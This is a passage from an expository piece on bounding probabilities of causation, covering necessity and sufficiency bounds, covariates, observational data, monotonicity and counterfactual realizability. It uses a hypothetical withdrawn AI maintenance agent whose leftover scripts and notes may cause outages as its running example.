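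Further experiments cannot, in general, confirm the assumptions. Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved this in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, even for a researcher who can run every conceivable experiment as often as desired. They counted an assumption as verifiable if some series of tests would eventually accept it whenever it is true, while keeping the risk of accepting it when false below a fixed limit. No assumption that would generally let us calculate the probability of necessity from experiments is verifiable in this sense, even if the researcher already knows the order in time of all the variables.

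In the running example, if we assume that the agent's leftovers never prevent an outage, only population A fits the results. But population B produces the same results, so the trial can't confirm the assumption. A trial could refute it if outages were rarer after withdrawal than without deployment, because the leftovers must then have prevented some.

### More companies, or more detail about each

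Adding companies makes the estimated average more precise, but Holland pointed out that the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit "no matter how carefully we estimate it". The average would be relevant to each company if the treatment had the same effect on all of them. With a yes-or-no outcome, the effect on one company can only be 1, 0 or −1, so if the average is 0.2, the effect must differ between companies. A constant effect is more plausible for an outcome like hours of downtime, where an agent might add about two hours at every company.

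Holland suggested a partial check on whether the effect is constant: estimate the average separately in several subgroups. If the averages differ, the effect isn't constant, but they can also agree when it varies. In an earlier example, half of all companies had fragile servers and half had sturdy ones, and retained influence was 20 points in both halves. The effect still differed between companies within each half, as it must when the average is 20 points.

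Recording more about each company is more promising. Take that same example, in which the overall outage rates are again 60% and 40%. We can apply step 3 of the argument within each half to find the lowest and highest probability of necessity that fits the data:

| | Outages if never deployed | Outages after withdrawal | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile companies | 60% | 80% | 1/4 to 1/2 |
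| Sturdy companies | 20% | 40% | 1/2 to 1 |
| All companies, using both rows | 40% | 60% | 1/3 to 2/3 |

Knowing which companies are fragile rules out population B, in which the probability was 1. The probability that our company's outage needed the agent is at most one half if the company is fragile, and at least one half if it is sturdy. The extra detail therefore narrows the range of possible probabilities but doesn't reduce it to a single value.

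The range disappears when the recorded traits predict the outcome perfectly under at least one condition. In the driver version of population B, a trial that recorded each company's disk model would find that some models always crash with the new driver and never with the old one, and the others do the reverse. We would then know every company's type. But most real outages also depend on things nobody recorded, such as a technician's mistake or a burst of traffic.

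### Testing the same company twice

Another approach is to observe one company under both conditions, one after the other. Holland set out two assumptions that would make this work, and both are reasonable for something like a light switch. "Temporal stability" means that the outcome under a condition doesn't depend on when the condition applies. "Causal transience" means that going through the first condition and being measured doesn't change the unit enough to affect the second result.

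The order of the conditions matters. If the company deploys and withdraws the agent first, it can't go back to never having deployed it. Assuming causal transience would then mean assuming that the agent's retained influence is zero, as in the switchback experiments described earlier.

The company could instead record outages for six months without the agent, deploy and withdraw it, then record outages for another six months. The first period would then contain nothing the agent left behind, but the comparison would still require temporal stability. Suppose the company has no outage in the first period and one in the second. The agent may have caused the outage, or the disks may have worn out. Even if nothing wore out, the outage could have fallen in the second period by chance.

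A second, similar company can stand in for the first only if both would respond in the same way to each condition, an assumption Holland called unit homogeneity. Laboratory scientists make this assumption plausible by preparing samples that look identical in every relevant respect. Two copies of an agent can be identical in this way, but the companies they work in usually aren't. Software comes closer to meeting the assumption than a company does, because an operator can sometimes save its complete state and restart from it.

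### The agent's own explanation

Agents often leave notes on what they did and why. Suppose investigators read the notes after the trial and, at 40 of the 120 companies with outages in the withdrawn group, find a risky change that could explain the outage. In population A, those could be exactly the 40 companies where the agent made the difference. In population B, the agent made the difference at all 120, and investigators relying on the notes would miss two thirds of them. The outage rates are the same either way, so we can't use them to judge how far to trust the notes.

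Fragility existed before the trial, so we could compare fragile companies that withdrew an agent with fragile companies that never had one. We can't make the same comparison using the companies' notes, because companies that never deployed an agent have none. We therefore can't pick out the ones where an agent would have made a risky change and check how often they had outages.

We could also ask the agent whether the outage would have happened without it. Even an honest agent with perfect recall has seen only the history in which the company deployed it. Its answer would therefore be a prediction based on its understanding of the company, and we would need reasons to trust that understanding, as we would with a human expert.

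The notes can still help an engineer decide what to test. If they record that the agent installed a new disk driver, the engineer can test that driver and the old one on the same model of disk. If the disk crashes only with the new driver, that is good evidence about how the outage happened, but the engineer still has to work out whether the company's own staff would have installed the same driver that spring.

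## Bounds on the single case and the assumptions that narrow them

The outage rates in the running example are 60% after withdrawal and 40% without deployment. The probability of necessity is the share of companies with an outage after withdrawal that would have had none without the agent. The two rates rule out some values of this probability but don't determine it. Other data and further assumptions can rule out more.

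### Necessity, sufficiency and both together

Besides the probability of necessity, Pearl defined two related quantities. The probability of sufficiency is the share of companies that would have had an outage if they had deployed and then withdrawn an agent, among those that never deployed one and had no outage. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of all companies that are of the caused type, meaning they would have an outage after withdrawal and none without deployment.

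Let p1 be the outage rate after withdrawal, p0 the rate without deployment, and c the share of companies of the caused type. The two rates fix the other three shares once we know c:

Doomed = p1 − c

Immune = 1 − p0 − c

Prevented = c − (p1 − p0)

None of these shares can be negative, and neither can c, so

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ c ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Jin Tian and Pearl derived these bounds in 2000 and showed that they are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions. In the running example, c lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Dividing c by p1 gives a probability of necessity between 1/3 and 1, with populations A and B at the two ends. Dividing c by 1 − p0 gives the same range for the probability of sufficiency.

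Courts have often held a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the rate of harm. Tian and Pearl pointed out that this rule is conservative. The lower limit on necessity, 1 − p0/p1, exceeds one half whenever p1 is more than twice p0, but necessity can also exceed one half when p1/p0 is smaller. Here p1/p0 is 1.5, so a court using the doubling rule would reject every company's claim, even though the agent may have made the difference in every case.

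The interval for c is 0.4 wide. Its width is always the smallest of p1, 1 − p1, p0 and 1 − p0. Suppose p1 is at least as large as p0. The lower limit is then p1 − p0, and subtracting it from the two possible upper limits, p1 and 1 − p0, leaves p0 and 1 − p1. The width is the smaller of these, which is also the smallest of all four because p1 is at least p0 and 1 − p0 is at least 1 − p1. The same argument works with the roles reversed when p1 is below p0. The interval therefore shrinks to a single value only if the outcome is certain to happen, or certain not to happen, under one of the two conditions. It is widest when both rates are 50%.

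Similar bounds exist for more than two conditions. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that a single formula gives the sharp bounds for any finite number of treatments and outcomes when researchers have both experimental and observational data. In the running example, we might ask how many companies would have an outage if they withdrew the agent, but not if they kept it or had never deployed it. Since 70% of companies that keep their agents have an outage, at most 30% of all companies can be in this group. That is up to half of the companies with an outage after withdrawal, but the trial results are also compatible with none.

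### Using what we know about each company

Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds from covariates, which here are company traits recorded before the trial. We compute the bounds on c within each group of similar companies and then average them. The interval narrows to a single value only if, in every group, the outcome is certain under one of the conditions.

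Earlier, dividing companies into fragile and sturdy ones lowered the upper limit on necessity from 1 to 2/3 but left the lower limit at 1/3. The lower limit rises only if the agent's leftovers make outages more common in some groups and less common in others, according to a result that Deja (2026) cites in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*. Suppose half of all companies use disk model A and half use disk model B:

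| | Outages if never deployed | Outages after withdrawal | Share of the caused type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk model A | 20% | 90% | 70% to 80% |
| Disk model B | 60% | 30% | 0% to 30% |
| All companies | 40% | 60% | 35% to 55% |

Necessity now lies between 58% and 92%. The overall outage rates haven't changed, but at a randomly chosen company that had an outage after withdrawal, the agent more likely than not made the difference.

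The bounds can narrow much further. In *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, Shu, Lei and Li (2027) invent a study of 900 people and a diabetes drug. They ask what percentage of people would stay healthy if they took the drug regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop diabetes if they never took it. The overall figures allow anything from 0% to 55.1%. Including family history in the calculation lowers the upper limit to 3.3%.

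Recording more traits also divides the companies into smaller groups. Fifteen yes-or-no traits produce 32,768 combinations. Deja cites a simulation with five million experimental and five million observational cases, in which only 529 of those combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both datasets. Deja's own method merges combinations with similar outcomes into a few groups. In simulations with 1,500 units and three underlying types of unit, it narrowed the bounds 80% to 85% as much as the full set of traits would. Real companies may not fall so neatly into a few types.

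### Adding records of companies that chose for themselves

Outside the trial, operators decide for themselves whether to use an agent. Suppose that half of all companies choose to deploy one and later withdraw it, while the other half never deploy one. Their records show the following shares of all companies:

| Company's own choice | Outage | No outage |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, then withdrew | 45% | 5% |
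| Never deployed | 5% | 45% |

Outages struck 90% of the companies that chose an agent and only 10% of the others. Anyone who treated these records as a randomized trial would conclude that necessity is at least 89%. In fact, the records alone are compatible with any value from 0 to 1, because the companies that chose agents may have been more prone to outages anyway. The trial alone doesn't limit necessity for these companies either, since they may differ from the average company in the trial. Using both together, we can work out how they would have fared without an agent:

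1. In the trial, the outage rate without deployment was 40%, so 40% of all companies would have an outage if nobody deployed an agent.
2. The records show that companies that chose not to deploy account for 5 of those 40 percentage points.
3. The other 35 points must come from companies that chose to deploy. They are half of all companies, so 70% of them would have had an outage anyway.

For companies that chose an agent, the outage rate is therefore 90% with deployment and withdrawal and 70% without. By the earlier bounds, c is between 0.2 and 0.3 in this group. Dividing by 0.9 gives a probability of necessity between 0.22 and 0.33.

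This range is lower than the trial's because it covers only companies that chose to deploy an agent. The same calculation for companies that chose not to deploy gives an outage rate of 10% without an agent and 30% if they had deployed and withdrawn one. For an outage at one of these companies, necessity would be between 2/3 and 1. The trial's withdrawn group includes both kinds of company because it was assigned at random, and three quarters of its outages occur at companies that would have chosen an agent anyway. Weighting the two ranges by these shares of outages puts necessity in the trial group between 1/3 and 1/2. The records therefore lower the upper limit for the trial group too, even though its companies didn't choose whether to deploy. But for a company that bought its agent voluntarily and is now suing the supplier, the range from 0.22 to 0.33 applies.

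Combining the two sources requires the trial and the records to cover the same population. It also requires an agent to have the same effect whether a company chose it or was assigned it. This might fail if companies supervise an agent more closely when they picked it themselves. Some mismatches would be visible in the data. Since 45% of all companies chose an agent and had an outage, the outage rate with everyone assigned to deploy and withdraw can't be below 45%, so a lower rate in the trial would indicate a mismatch. Deja uses a design that collects both kinds of data from one population by randomly assigning each unit to receive the treatment, go without it or choose freely.

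Deja also uses a vaccine example to show how much the records can matter. Trial data alone put the share of people who would survive only if vaccinated at 20% to 57% among older patients and 10% to 55% among younger ones. These ranges overlap too much to settle who should get a scarce vaccine first. Adding records of people's own choices could narrow them to 20% to 40% for older patients and 40% to 55% for younger ones, which would put younger patients first.

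### How much data the bounds need

So far we have treated the outage rates as known exactly, but they are estimates from a trial with 200 companies in each group. The resulting estimate of the lower limit on necessity is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 47%.

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculated how many cases are enough to estimate the limits on c to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. In the worst case, 1,921 cases in the trial and the same number in the records are enough. An earlier method required 6,147 in the trial. In their simulations, the average error fell below 5 points with fewer than 300 cases, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. Individual estimates still varied considerably with 481 cases. Estimating necessity to within 5 points would take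 more data, because dividing by the outage rate magnifies the errors in c.

### Assuming that the leftovers never help

Monotonicity here means that the agent's leftovers never prevent an outage. The prevented share is then zero, so c = p1 − p0 = 0.2, and the probability of necessity in the trial group is exactly 1/3. For companies that chose an agent, it is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

In both groups, assuming monotonicity gives the lowest value in the range. The trial fixes the difference between outages caused and outages prevented, so if the leftovers prevented more outages, they must also have caused more. A supplier defending a lawsuit would therefore benefit from arguing that its agent's leftovers never prevented an outage, while a customer would benefit from showing that they often did.

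A trial refutes monotonicity if outages are less common after withdrawal than without deployment, even if this happens in only one group of similar companies, as with disk model B. Tian and Pearl found another test that uses both a trial and records. Under monotonicity, the outage rate in the records must lie between the two rates in the trial, which it does here, at 50%. If it were 65%, the companies that chose not to deploy would have had fewer outages with an agent, so the leftovers would have prevented some.

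Monotonicity is implausible for a maintenance agent, because its job was to prevent outages and some of its scripts probably still do after it is gone. The assumption is easier to defend for a single leftover, such as a forgotten password useful only to an intruder.

A weaker assumption allows the leftovers to prevent outages at a small share of companies. If that share is at most 5%, necessity in the trial group lies between 33% and 42%. If it is at most 10%, the upper limit is 50%. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian, 2026) extends such limits to several treatments and to outcomes with several ordered levels. It uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest values among all the mixes of response types that fit the data and assumptions. If no mix fits, researchers have to revise the assumptions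 because they contradict the data.

### Assuming that companies keep their rank

For an outcome such as hours of downtime, rank preservation is the assumption that companies would rank in the same order whether they had all deployed and then withdrawn the agent or had never deployed it. Suppose a company has nine hours of downtime after withdrawing its agent, more downtime than 80% of the companies in its group. If the company at the same percentile of the never-deployed group had six hours, then under this assumption the first company would also have had six hours if it had never deployed the agent, so the agent caused three hours of its downtime.

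Rank preservation gives an answer for each company, which monotonicity usually doesn't. If a company counts as having an outage when its downtime passes some threshold, and 60% of companies pass it after withdrawal but 40% would without deployment, necessity is again 1/3. The 40% of companies with the most downtime would pass the threshold either way, and the next 20% pass it only because of the agent.

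Rank preservation is a strong assumption. We can always match two groups by rank, so their downtime figures alone can't refute it. Traits recorded before the trial provide a partial test. If companies keep their rank, companies with old disks should make up about the same proportion of the tenth with the most downtime in both groups. A clear difference would refute the assumption, but similar proportions would not prove it. The assumption is implausible when an agent affects some companies much more than others. For example, it might write hundreds of scripts for a well-run company that gave it broad access, and move that company from the least downtime to the most.

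Without rank preservation, outcomes like downtime are harder to handle than yes-or-no outcomes. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines necessity for such outcomes using two thresholds. For example, we might ask what share of companies with at least ten hours of downtime after withdrawal would have had less than five if the agent had never been deployed. Suppose 30% of companies have at least ten hours after withdrawal, while without deployment 10% would have had at least ten and 25% at least five. The share then lies between 17% and 100%. Monotonicity, the assumption that the agent didn't reduce any company's downtime, lowers the upper limit only to 67%, because it doesn't limit how much downtime the agent added.

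### Assuming how strongly the two outcomes are related

Instead of ruling out a response type, we can assume a correlation between the two potential outcomes. The correlation is positive if companies that have outages after withdrawal tend to be the ones that would have had them anyway. Write it as ρ. The share of doomed companies is then

p1 × p0 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)p0(1 − p0)) = 0.24 + 0.24ρ

Subtracting this from 0.6 gives the caused share, and dividing that share by 0.6 gives a probability of necessity of 0.6 − 0.4ρ in the trial group.

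| Assumed correlation ρ | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 2/3, the highest possible | 33% |

Someone who can't defend a single value of ρ can defend a range. Wu and Wang note that assuming a positive correlation is often reasonable and can narrow the bounds substantially. The assumption is reasonable for companies because old hardware and careless staff make outages more likely with or without an agent. If ρ is at least zero, necessity lies between 33% and 60%. The assumption is doubtful when an agent swaps one weakness for another, for example by replacing a driver that crashes some disks with one that crashes others.

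The trial is compatible with every value of ρ from −1 to 2/3. The records of companies' own choices put the trial group's necessity between 1/3 and 1/2, which narrows the range of ρ to between 0.25 and 2/3.

Chaoge and colleagues apply the same idea to measured outcomes. They used data on 4,642 births in Pennsylvania to study babies who weighed at least 3,000 grams and whose mothers did not smoke. They estimated that between 6.3% and 14.3% of these babies would have weighed less than 2,500 grams if their mothers had smoked. Assuming a correlation of zero or more lowered the upper limit to 9.7%, close to the 8.8% they got by assuming monotonicity. All these figures also depend on the assumption that the recorded traits account for every relevant difference between smokers and non-smokers.

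If the range assumed for the correlation is too narrow, the resulting bounds can exclude the true value. In nine further simulations, Chaoge and colleagues compared several ranges. The narrowest, which stood for expert knowledge, produced bounds entirely above the true average in all nine. Assuming only that the correlation was zero or more produced bounds that contained the true average in eight of the nine.

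### If outages are partly a matter of chance

So far, each company has had a definite outcome under each condition. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) instead allows an outcome to remain a matter of chance even after every cause has taken its value. Whether the world works this way is disputed, but we can calculate what it would imply for the running example.

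Suppose all the remaining variation is chance and no hidden factor makes one company more prone to outages than another. Every company then has a 60% chance of an outage after withdrawal and a 40% chance without deployment. The outage that happened gives us no information about whether one would have happened without the agent, so the probability of necessity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Assuming a correlation of zero gives the same answer.

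Chance alone does not narrow the bounds. Watson and Beckers prove that, without further restrictions, models with chance and models without it allow the same combinations of treatments and potential outcomes. Necessity in the trial group therefore still lies between 1/3 and 1, and the range for companies that chose an agent is unchanged. The figure of 0.6 depends on the assumption that nothing is hidden.

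That assumption is easy to refute. If companies have either fragile or sturdy servers, as in the earlier example, the same calculation gives 0.4 for fragile companies and 0.8 for sturdy ones. The average over all companies with outages is 0.53. The records of companies' own choices also contradict the assumption. If nothing were hidden, companies that chose an agent would have had outages at the trial's rate of 60%, but 90% of them did.

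The figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of blame, because the formula 1 − p0 doesn't include the outage rate after withdrawal. If an agent's leftovers had no effect and the outage rate was 40% either way, the probability of necessity would still be 0.6, because the outage might by chance not have happened without them.

Watson and Beckers also study weaker assumptions, such as stochastic monotonicity, under which the leftovers never lower any company's chance of an outage, though they may still happen to prevent one. In our trial, this gives a range from 1/3 to 2/3. The upper limit would be correct if 20% of companies were certain to have an outage after withdrawal and certain not to without deployment, while the other 80% had a 50% chance of an outage in either case. The assumption has to pass the same test against the records as ordinary monotonicity. In a medical treatment example,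 it lowered the upper limit on the share of patients harmed from 16% to 11.5%.

We can also assume that no company's outcome is nearly certain. If every company's chance of an outage is between 10% and 90% under both conditions, necessity in our trial lies between 0.45 and 0.85. Watson and Beckers tested this kind of assumption on data about education and income, and the width of the interval for necessity shrank from 0.344 to 0.069. They could choose the right limits because they had built the model that produced the data. If the limits are wrong, the bounds can miss the true value. The assumption is implausible for deterministic software faults, because some bugs crash a server every time.

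### Assuming that we know how the agent had its effect

A mediator is something through which a treatment affects the outcome. Suppose the agent's leftovers can cause outages only through one faulty script, and that the agent installed this script without regard to how prone each company was to outages. In the trial, the script is present at half of the companies that withdrew an agent and at none of those that never deployed one. Outages occur at 80% of the companies with the script and 40% of those without it.

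If a company withdrew its agent and doesn't have the script, its outage would have happened without the agent. Companies with the script have an outage rate of 80%, which would have been 40% without the script, so the usual bounds put necessity for them between 1/2 and 3/4. Across all companies with an outage after withdrawal, necessity lies between 1/3 and 1/2.

The lower limit is the same as before. Shu and colleagues likewise find that mediators lower only the upper limit, whereas covariates can also raise the lower limit. Their results cover mediators that carry all or only part of an effect.

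Part of the assumption can be tested. If it holds, companies that withdrew an agent but don't have the script should have outages at the same rate as companies that never deployed one. If their rate were 55% instead of 40%, either the leftovers would be causing outages in some other way or the agent would have tended to leave the script off the most fragile servers. A matching rate would support the assumption, but it could also occur if another effect of the leftovers and a bias in where the agent left the script canceled out.

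Researchers rarely know every route of an agent's influence, since an agent can leave behind scripts, memories, settings and staff habits. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, let researchers enter whatever they know about covariates and mediators as constraints in an optimization problem, and the covariates can come from separate datasets. The method still requires certain independence conditions. For example, among companies with the same covariates, how a company would fare with the script must not depend on whether it chose to deploy an agent.

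### From a class of companies to one company

Even an exact probability of necessity, such as the 1/3 we get by assuming monotonicity, describes a class of companies, so we can't tell from it at which of them the agent made the difference.

The same company also belongs to many classes. It may be among the companies that chose their agent, those that run fragile servers and those that have the faulty script, and the probability of necessity can differ between these classes. None of these probabilities is uniquely the company's own, though one from a class that accounts for more relevant facts is usually more informative.

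The probability gives a definite answer about a single company only when it is 0 or 1, because the answer is then the same for every company in the class. In the script example, the probability is 0 for companies where an engineer finds no script, so the engineer can conclude that the agent did not make the difference, provided the script was the only route for the agent's influence. If a certain kind of outage never happens without something an agent left behind, the probability is 1, and the agent made the difference in every such case.

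A trial alone cannot prove that such an outage never happens at companies that never deployed the agent. If none of the 200 companies in the never-deployed group has one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the rate after withdrawal is 60%, the probability of necessity could then be as low as 97.5%. To be sure that it is exactly 100%, the engineer would need to know something about the mechanism, for example that the outage requires a program that only the agent could have installed.

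## Counterfactual quantities that can be measured directly

Earlier, we combined a trial with records of companies' own choices and worked out that 70% of the companies that chose an agent would have had an outage without one. This is a counterfactual quantity in Pearl's notation, but an experiment can also measure it directly by asking each company what it would choose and then assigning it a condition at random. Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl introduced this procedure in 2015, although many researchers thought that experiments could never sample counterfactual quantities. In *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025), Raghavan and Bareinboim worked out which other counterfactual quantities an experiment can sample.

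### Sampling a quantity and computing it

Raghavan and Bareinboim call a quantity realizable if experimenters can measure all its variables on the same unit through some series of physical steps. Experimenters can then estimate the quantity by repeating those steps on other randomly chosen units. A quantity can be realizable even if it is not identified from existing data.

The 70% figure came from a subtraction that works only when companies have two options. Suppose instead that they choose between no agent, an agent from supplier A and an agent from supplier B, and withdraw any agent after a year. Half choose no agent, and a quarter choose each supplier. With the same outage figures as before, the subtraction gives 70% as the share of the two suppliers' combined customers who would have had an outage anyway. For supplier A's customers alone, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 100%,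 and a larger trial of the usual kind would not narrow that range.

If researchers write down each company's choice before the random draw, they can identify the companies that chose supplier A but drew no agent, and count how many had an outage. If 80% did, the researchers have sampled a quantity that they could not compute from the trial and the records.

### One pass through each mechanism

Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a unit can go through a given causal mechanism at most once, which limits what experimenters can sample. They call this the fundamental constraint of experimentation. A mechanism is the process behind one equation of a structural causal model, such as the process that turns a patient's treatment and state of health into a side effect. Doctors might reverse a drug with an antidote and then test a second drug, but the patient may have developed a tolerance in the meantime.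 So Raghavan and Bareinboim treat the patient in the second test as a new unit whose hidden traits are unknown.

An ordinary randomized trial replaces each unit's own choice with a random draw, so nobody learns what the unit would have chosen. It also applies the same assigned treatment to everything downstream. Experimenters can sometimes avoid one or both of these limitations by using methods that Raghavan and Bareinboim call counterfactual randomization.

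### Recording the choice before the draw

To keep a record of the unit's own choice, experimenters find out what it was about to do before they randomize what it does. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as interrupting a decision-maker just before it acts and treating the interrupted choice as its intention.

An intention can be informative even when it is usually wrong. *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, an earlier version of Raghavan and Bareinboim's paper, describes a hypothetical drug court where a judge sends offenders to counselling or peer support. Under the judge's decisions, 75% of high-risk offenders stay out of trouble for three months, but only 25% of low-risk ones do. In a trial, counselling works for 60% of each group. A court that followed the judge's choice for high-risk offenders and sent everyone else to counselling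 would succeed 63% of the time. It would succeed 75% of the time if it instead recorded the judge's intended choice in every case, followed it for high-risk offenders and did the opposite for low-risk ones.

### Changing what one process reads

Experimenters can also change the value that one downstream process reads for a variable, without changing the variable itself or affecting other processes. In Raghavan and Bareinboim's example, a computer system issues speeding tickets from camera footage, and an auditor suspects that it penalizes red cars. Colour might also affect tickets indirectly, if other drivers react to a red car in a way that changes its speed. Giving drivers cars of random colours would mix the two effects. Editing the colour in the footage changes only what the ticketing system reads, because the car's real colour has already had any effect on its speed.

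The edit can substitute for a real change of colour only if the footage fully reveals the colour and the system responds to nothing else about the edit. The method also works only on processes that respond to the variable directly, so experimenters can't use it to bypass an intermediate process and change the information a later one receives.

Researchers can, however, intervene several times on one unit. In another of the paper's examples, a college screens each applicant's CV with two models, one for admission and one for a scholarship. Researchers can put a name suggesting one race on the copy sent to the admissions model and a name suggesting another on the copy sent to the scholarship model. They can then measure how often an applicant passes the admissions screen under one perceived race and fails the scholarship screen under the other. In simulations, the researchers trained 1,000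 pairs of models to satisfy fairness tests based on ordinary interventions, and nearly half still discriminated by more than 5 percentage points on the counterfactual measure. Models trained on the counterfactual measure almost always met the requirement. The method assumes that nothing in the CV except the name reveals race.

### When two conditions conflict

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove a criterion for which quantities experimenters could sample if they could make every such separate change. To apply it, one traces each outcome in the quantity back through its causes and notes the condition under which each cause is needed. An experiment can sample the quantity if and only if no variable is needed under two conflicting conditions.

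| Quantity | What one company must supply | Can an experiment sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own choice, and its outcome under an assigned condition | One choice, one outcome | Yes |
| One program's action with a file, and another program's action without it | One action from each program | Yes, if each reads the file separately |
| A company's outcomes both with and without deployment | The same outcome twice | No |
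| A company's own choice, the outcome that followed, and its outcome under the other condition | The same outcome twice | No |

The third row is Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference, which Raghavan and Bareinboim derive from the once-only assumption. Researchers would need the fourth row to measure the probability of necessity directly, so the engineer cannot use these methods to learn whether the outcome at one company depended on the agent.

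### Asking operators before assigning withdrawal

Both methods apply to the withdrawal of AI systems, though Raghavan and Bareinboim do not discuss it. The two examples below use invented figures.

Suppose every company in a trial is running a maintenance agent. On the withdrawal date, each operator writes down whether they would withdraw the agent or keep it, and a coin toss then decides. Half of the operators write that they would withdraw it.

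| Operator's own choice | Outages if withdrawn | Outages if kept | Withdrawal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would withdraw | 55% | 85% | 30 points |
| Would keep | 65% | 55% | −10 points |
| All companies | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

The bottom row shows the result of the ordinary trial in the running example. Someone who saw only that row would recommend withdrawing every agent, which leaves 60% of companies with an outage. Letting operators decide which agents to withdraw lowers that to 55%, because they are good at telling which agents are doing harm. The 30-point figure is the average effect among the agents that operators would have withdrawn.

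The method depends on honest answers, and an operator who knows that a coin toss will decide may not think hard about the question. Researchers can check this by leaving some randomly chosen companies out of the coin toss and letting their operators act as they wish. If the recorded choices are accurate, about half of these operators should withdraw their agents, and about 55% of the companies should have an outage whether or not their operators withdrew the agents.

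The same experiment cannot measure retained influence among the agents that operators would have withdrawn. Researchers would need both the outcome at a company that never deployed an agent and the decision its operator would have made after watching one at work. The company's servers and staff would have to go through the year both with and without the agent, a conflict that the criterion rules out. Researchers could ask operators before deployment whether they expect to withdraw the agent, but they would be recording a forecast rather than a decision. They can measure retained influence among companies that would have chosen to deploy, because operators make that choice before the histories diverge.

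### Giving the old notes to one successor

Suppose a withdrawn agent leaves a memory file for two successors. One decides where to store data and the other makes backups. The file wrongly lists an ageing disk as reliable. A storage agent that reads this moves important data onto the disk, and a backup agent that reads it copies the disk less often. At each company, researchers decide at random, separately for each successor, whether to provide the file or a blank one.

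| Storage agent reads | Backup agent reads | Companies with an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Old notes | Old notes | 60% |
| Old notes | Blank | 50% |
| Blank | Old notes | 45% |
| Blank | Blank | 45% |

A trial that either kept or deleted the file would produce only the first and last rows. It would show that the notes account for 15 of the 20 points of retained influence in the running example, and that the other 5 come from other sources, such as old settings. The middle rows separate the channels by blanking one agent's copy at a time. Blanking only the storage agent's copy removes all 15 points, and blanking only the backup agent's copy removes 10. These reductions add up to more than 15 because most of the damage from the notes occurs only when both successors read them.

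In the second row, the storage agent acts as it would if the notes had survived, while the backup agent in the same deployment acts as it would if they had not. Researchers can record both agents' actions and count how often a storage agent with the notes uses the bad disk at a company where a backup agent without them copies that disk properly. A trial that treats the file the same way for both agents cannot provide this count.

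The design fails if the channels to the two successors share an intermediate step. Suppose a third program summarizes the file and both successors read only the summary. Measuring what the storage agent does with the notes and what the backup agent does without them would require the summarizer to read both the notes and a blank file. Researchers could send the summary to the storage agent and an empty page to the backup agent, but the summarizer might not have produced an empty page from a blank file.

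If the backup agent also reads messages from the storage agent, the old notes can still affect it through those messages even when the file is blank. The experiment is still useful, but it measures only the notes' direct effect through the file. An operator who did not know about the messages would mistake this for the notes' total effect.

### A simulation with four strategies

Raghavan and Bareinboim tested these methods on a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Each evening, a simulated user decides whether to use a social media platform on a desktop computer or a phone, and she wants to stay within a daily time limit. The platform exploits hidden preferences that also affect which device she feels like using. The device affects which advertisements she sees and how long she stays.

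| Strategy | Average outcome (share of evenings within the limit) |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 0.65 |
| Ignore it and use the device that is best on average | 0.70 |
| Note it, then use the device that works best given that inclination | 0.75 |
| Note it, log in on a randomly chosen device to see the advertisements, then choose the device to use | 0.80 |

In the last strategy, she sets the device twice in one evening, once for the advertisements and once for her actual use. She can do this because the two effects run through separate mechanisms. The researchers also ran learning algorithms for 2,000 rounds and averaged the results over 200 repetitions. The algorithm using the last strategy performed best, and a standard algorithm that treated her inclination and the advertisements as ordinary background information did much worse. The researchers prove that no other realizable strategy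 can beat the last one in bandit problems with this general structure.

The size of the gains depends on the model the researchers wrote. If no hidden factor linked the user's inclination to her outcome, noting her inclination would not help. The method also requires a causal graph (a diagram of which variables directly affect which others) and a setting where experimenters can separate the channels. Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge both limits.

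### Follow-up work in 2026

Park and Lee (2026), in *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits*, turn these experiments into options that a learning algorithm can choose between. In their example, a physician reads a patient's own description of their health while an AI tool reads a reworded version. They give rules for discarding combinations that conflict, duplicate one another or can never be best, but they assume that the causal graph is known. In a later, broader paper, they require researchers to state which experimental steps are available, because a counterfactual can have a precise mathematical definition even when no one can run the experiment.

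Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, give an algorithm that finds every quantity researchers can compute from the new kind of data, given a causal graph and a set of experiments. They also prove that if a quantity fails the criterion, no combination of realizable experiments can determine it exactly without assumptions beyond the graph. This result applies to the probability of necessity. The proof assumes that every combination of values has a nonzero probability, so it doesn't rule out the exceptions described earlier, where an outcome is certain under one condition. Researchers can also still add an assumption such as monotonicity.

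However, the new data can narrow the bounds on necessity. Suppose 90% of supplier A's customers have an outage after withdrawing their agents. The ordinary trial and the records show only that between 40% and 100% of them would have had one anyway, so necessity is between 0 and 67%. If researchers record choices before the draw and measure this rate as 80%, their formula narrows the range to between 11% and 22%. With only two options, the new data don't narrow the bounds, because the subtraction already gives the missing rate.

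Narrower bounds can change a decision. In a simulated addiction programme, Raghavan and Bareinboim assigned each type of participant a numerical benefit from counselling. Ordinary data put the average benefit between −1.3 and 1.6, which was too wide to show whether counselling everyone would help. When they split participants by the treatment each would naturally have received, the average benefit was between 5.7 and 11.6 for those who would have gone without counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would have received it. The best policy was therefore to counsel only those who would otherwise have gone without it.

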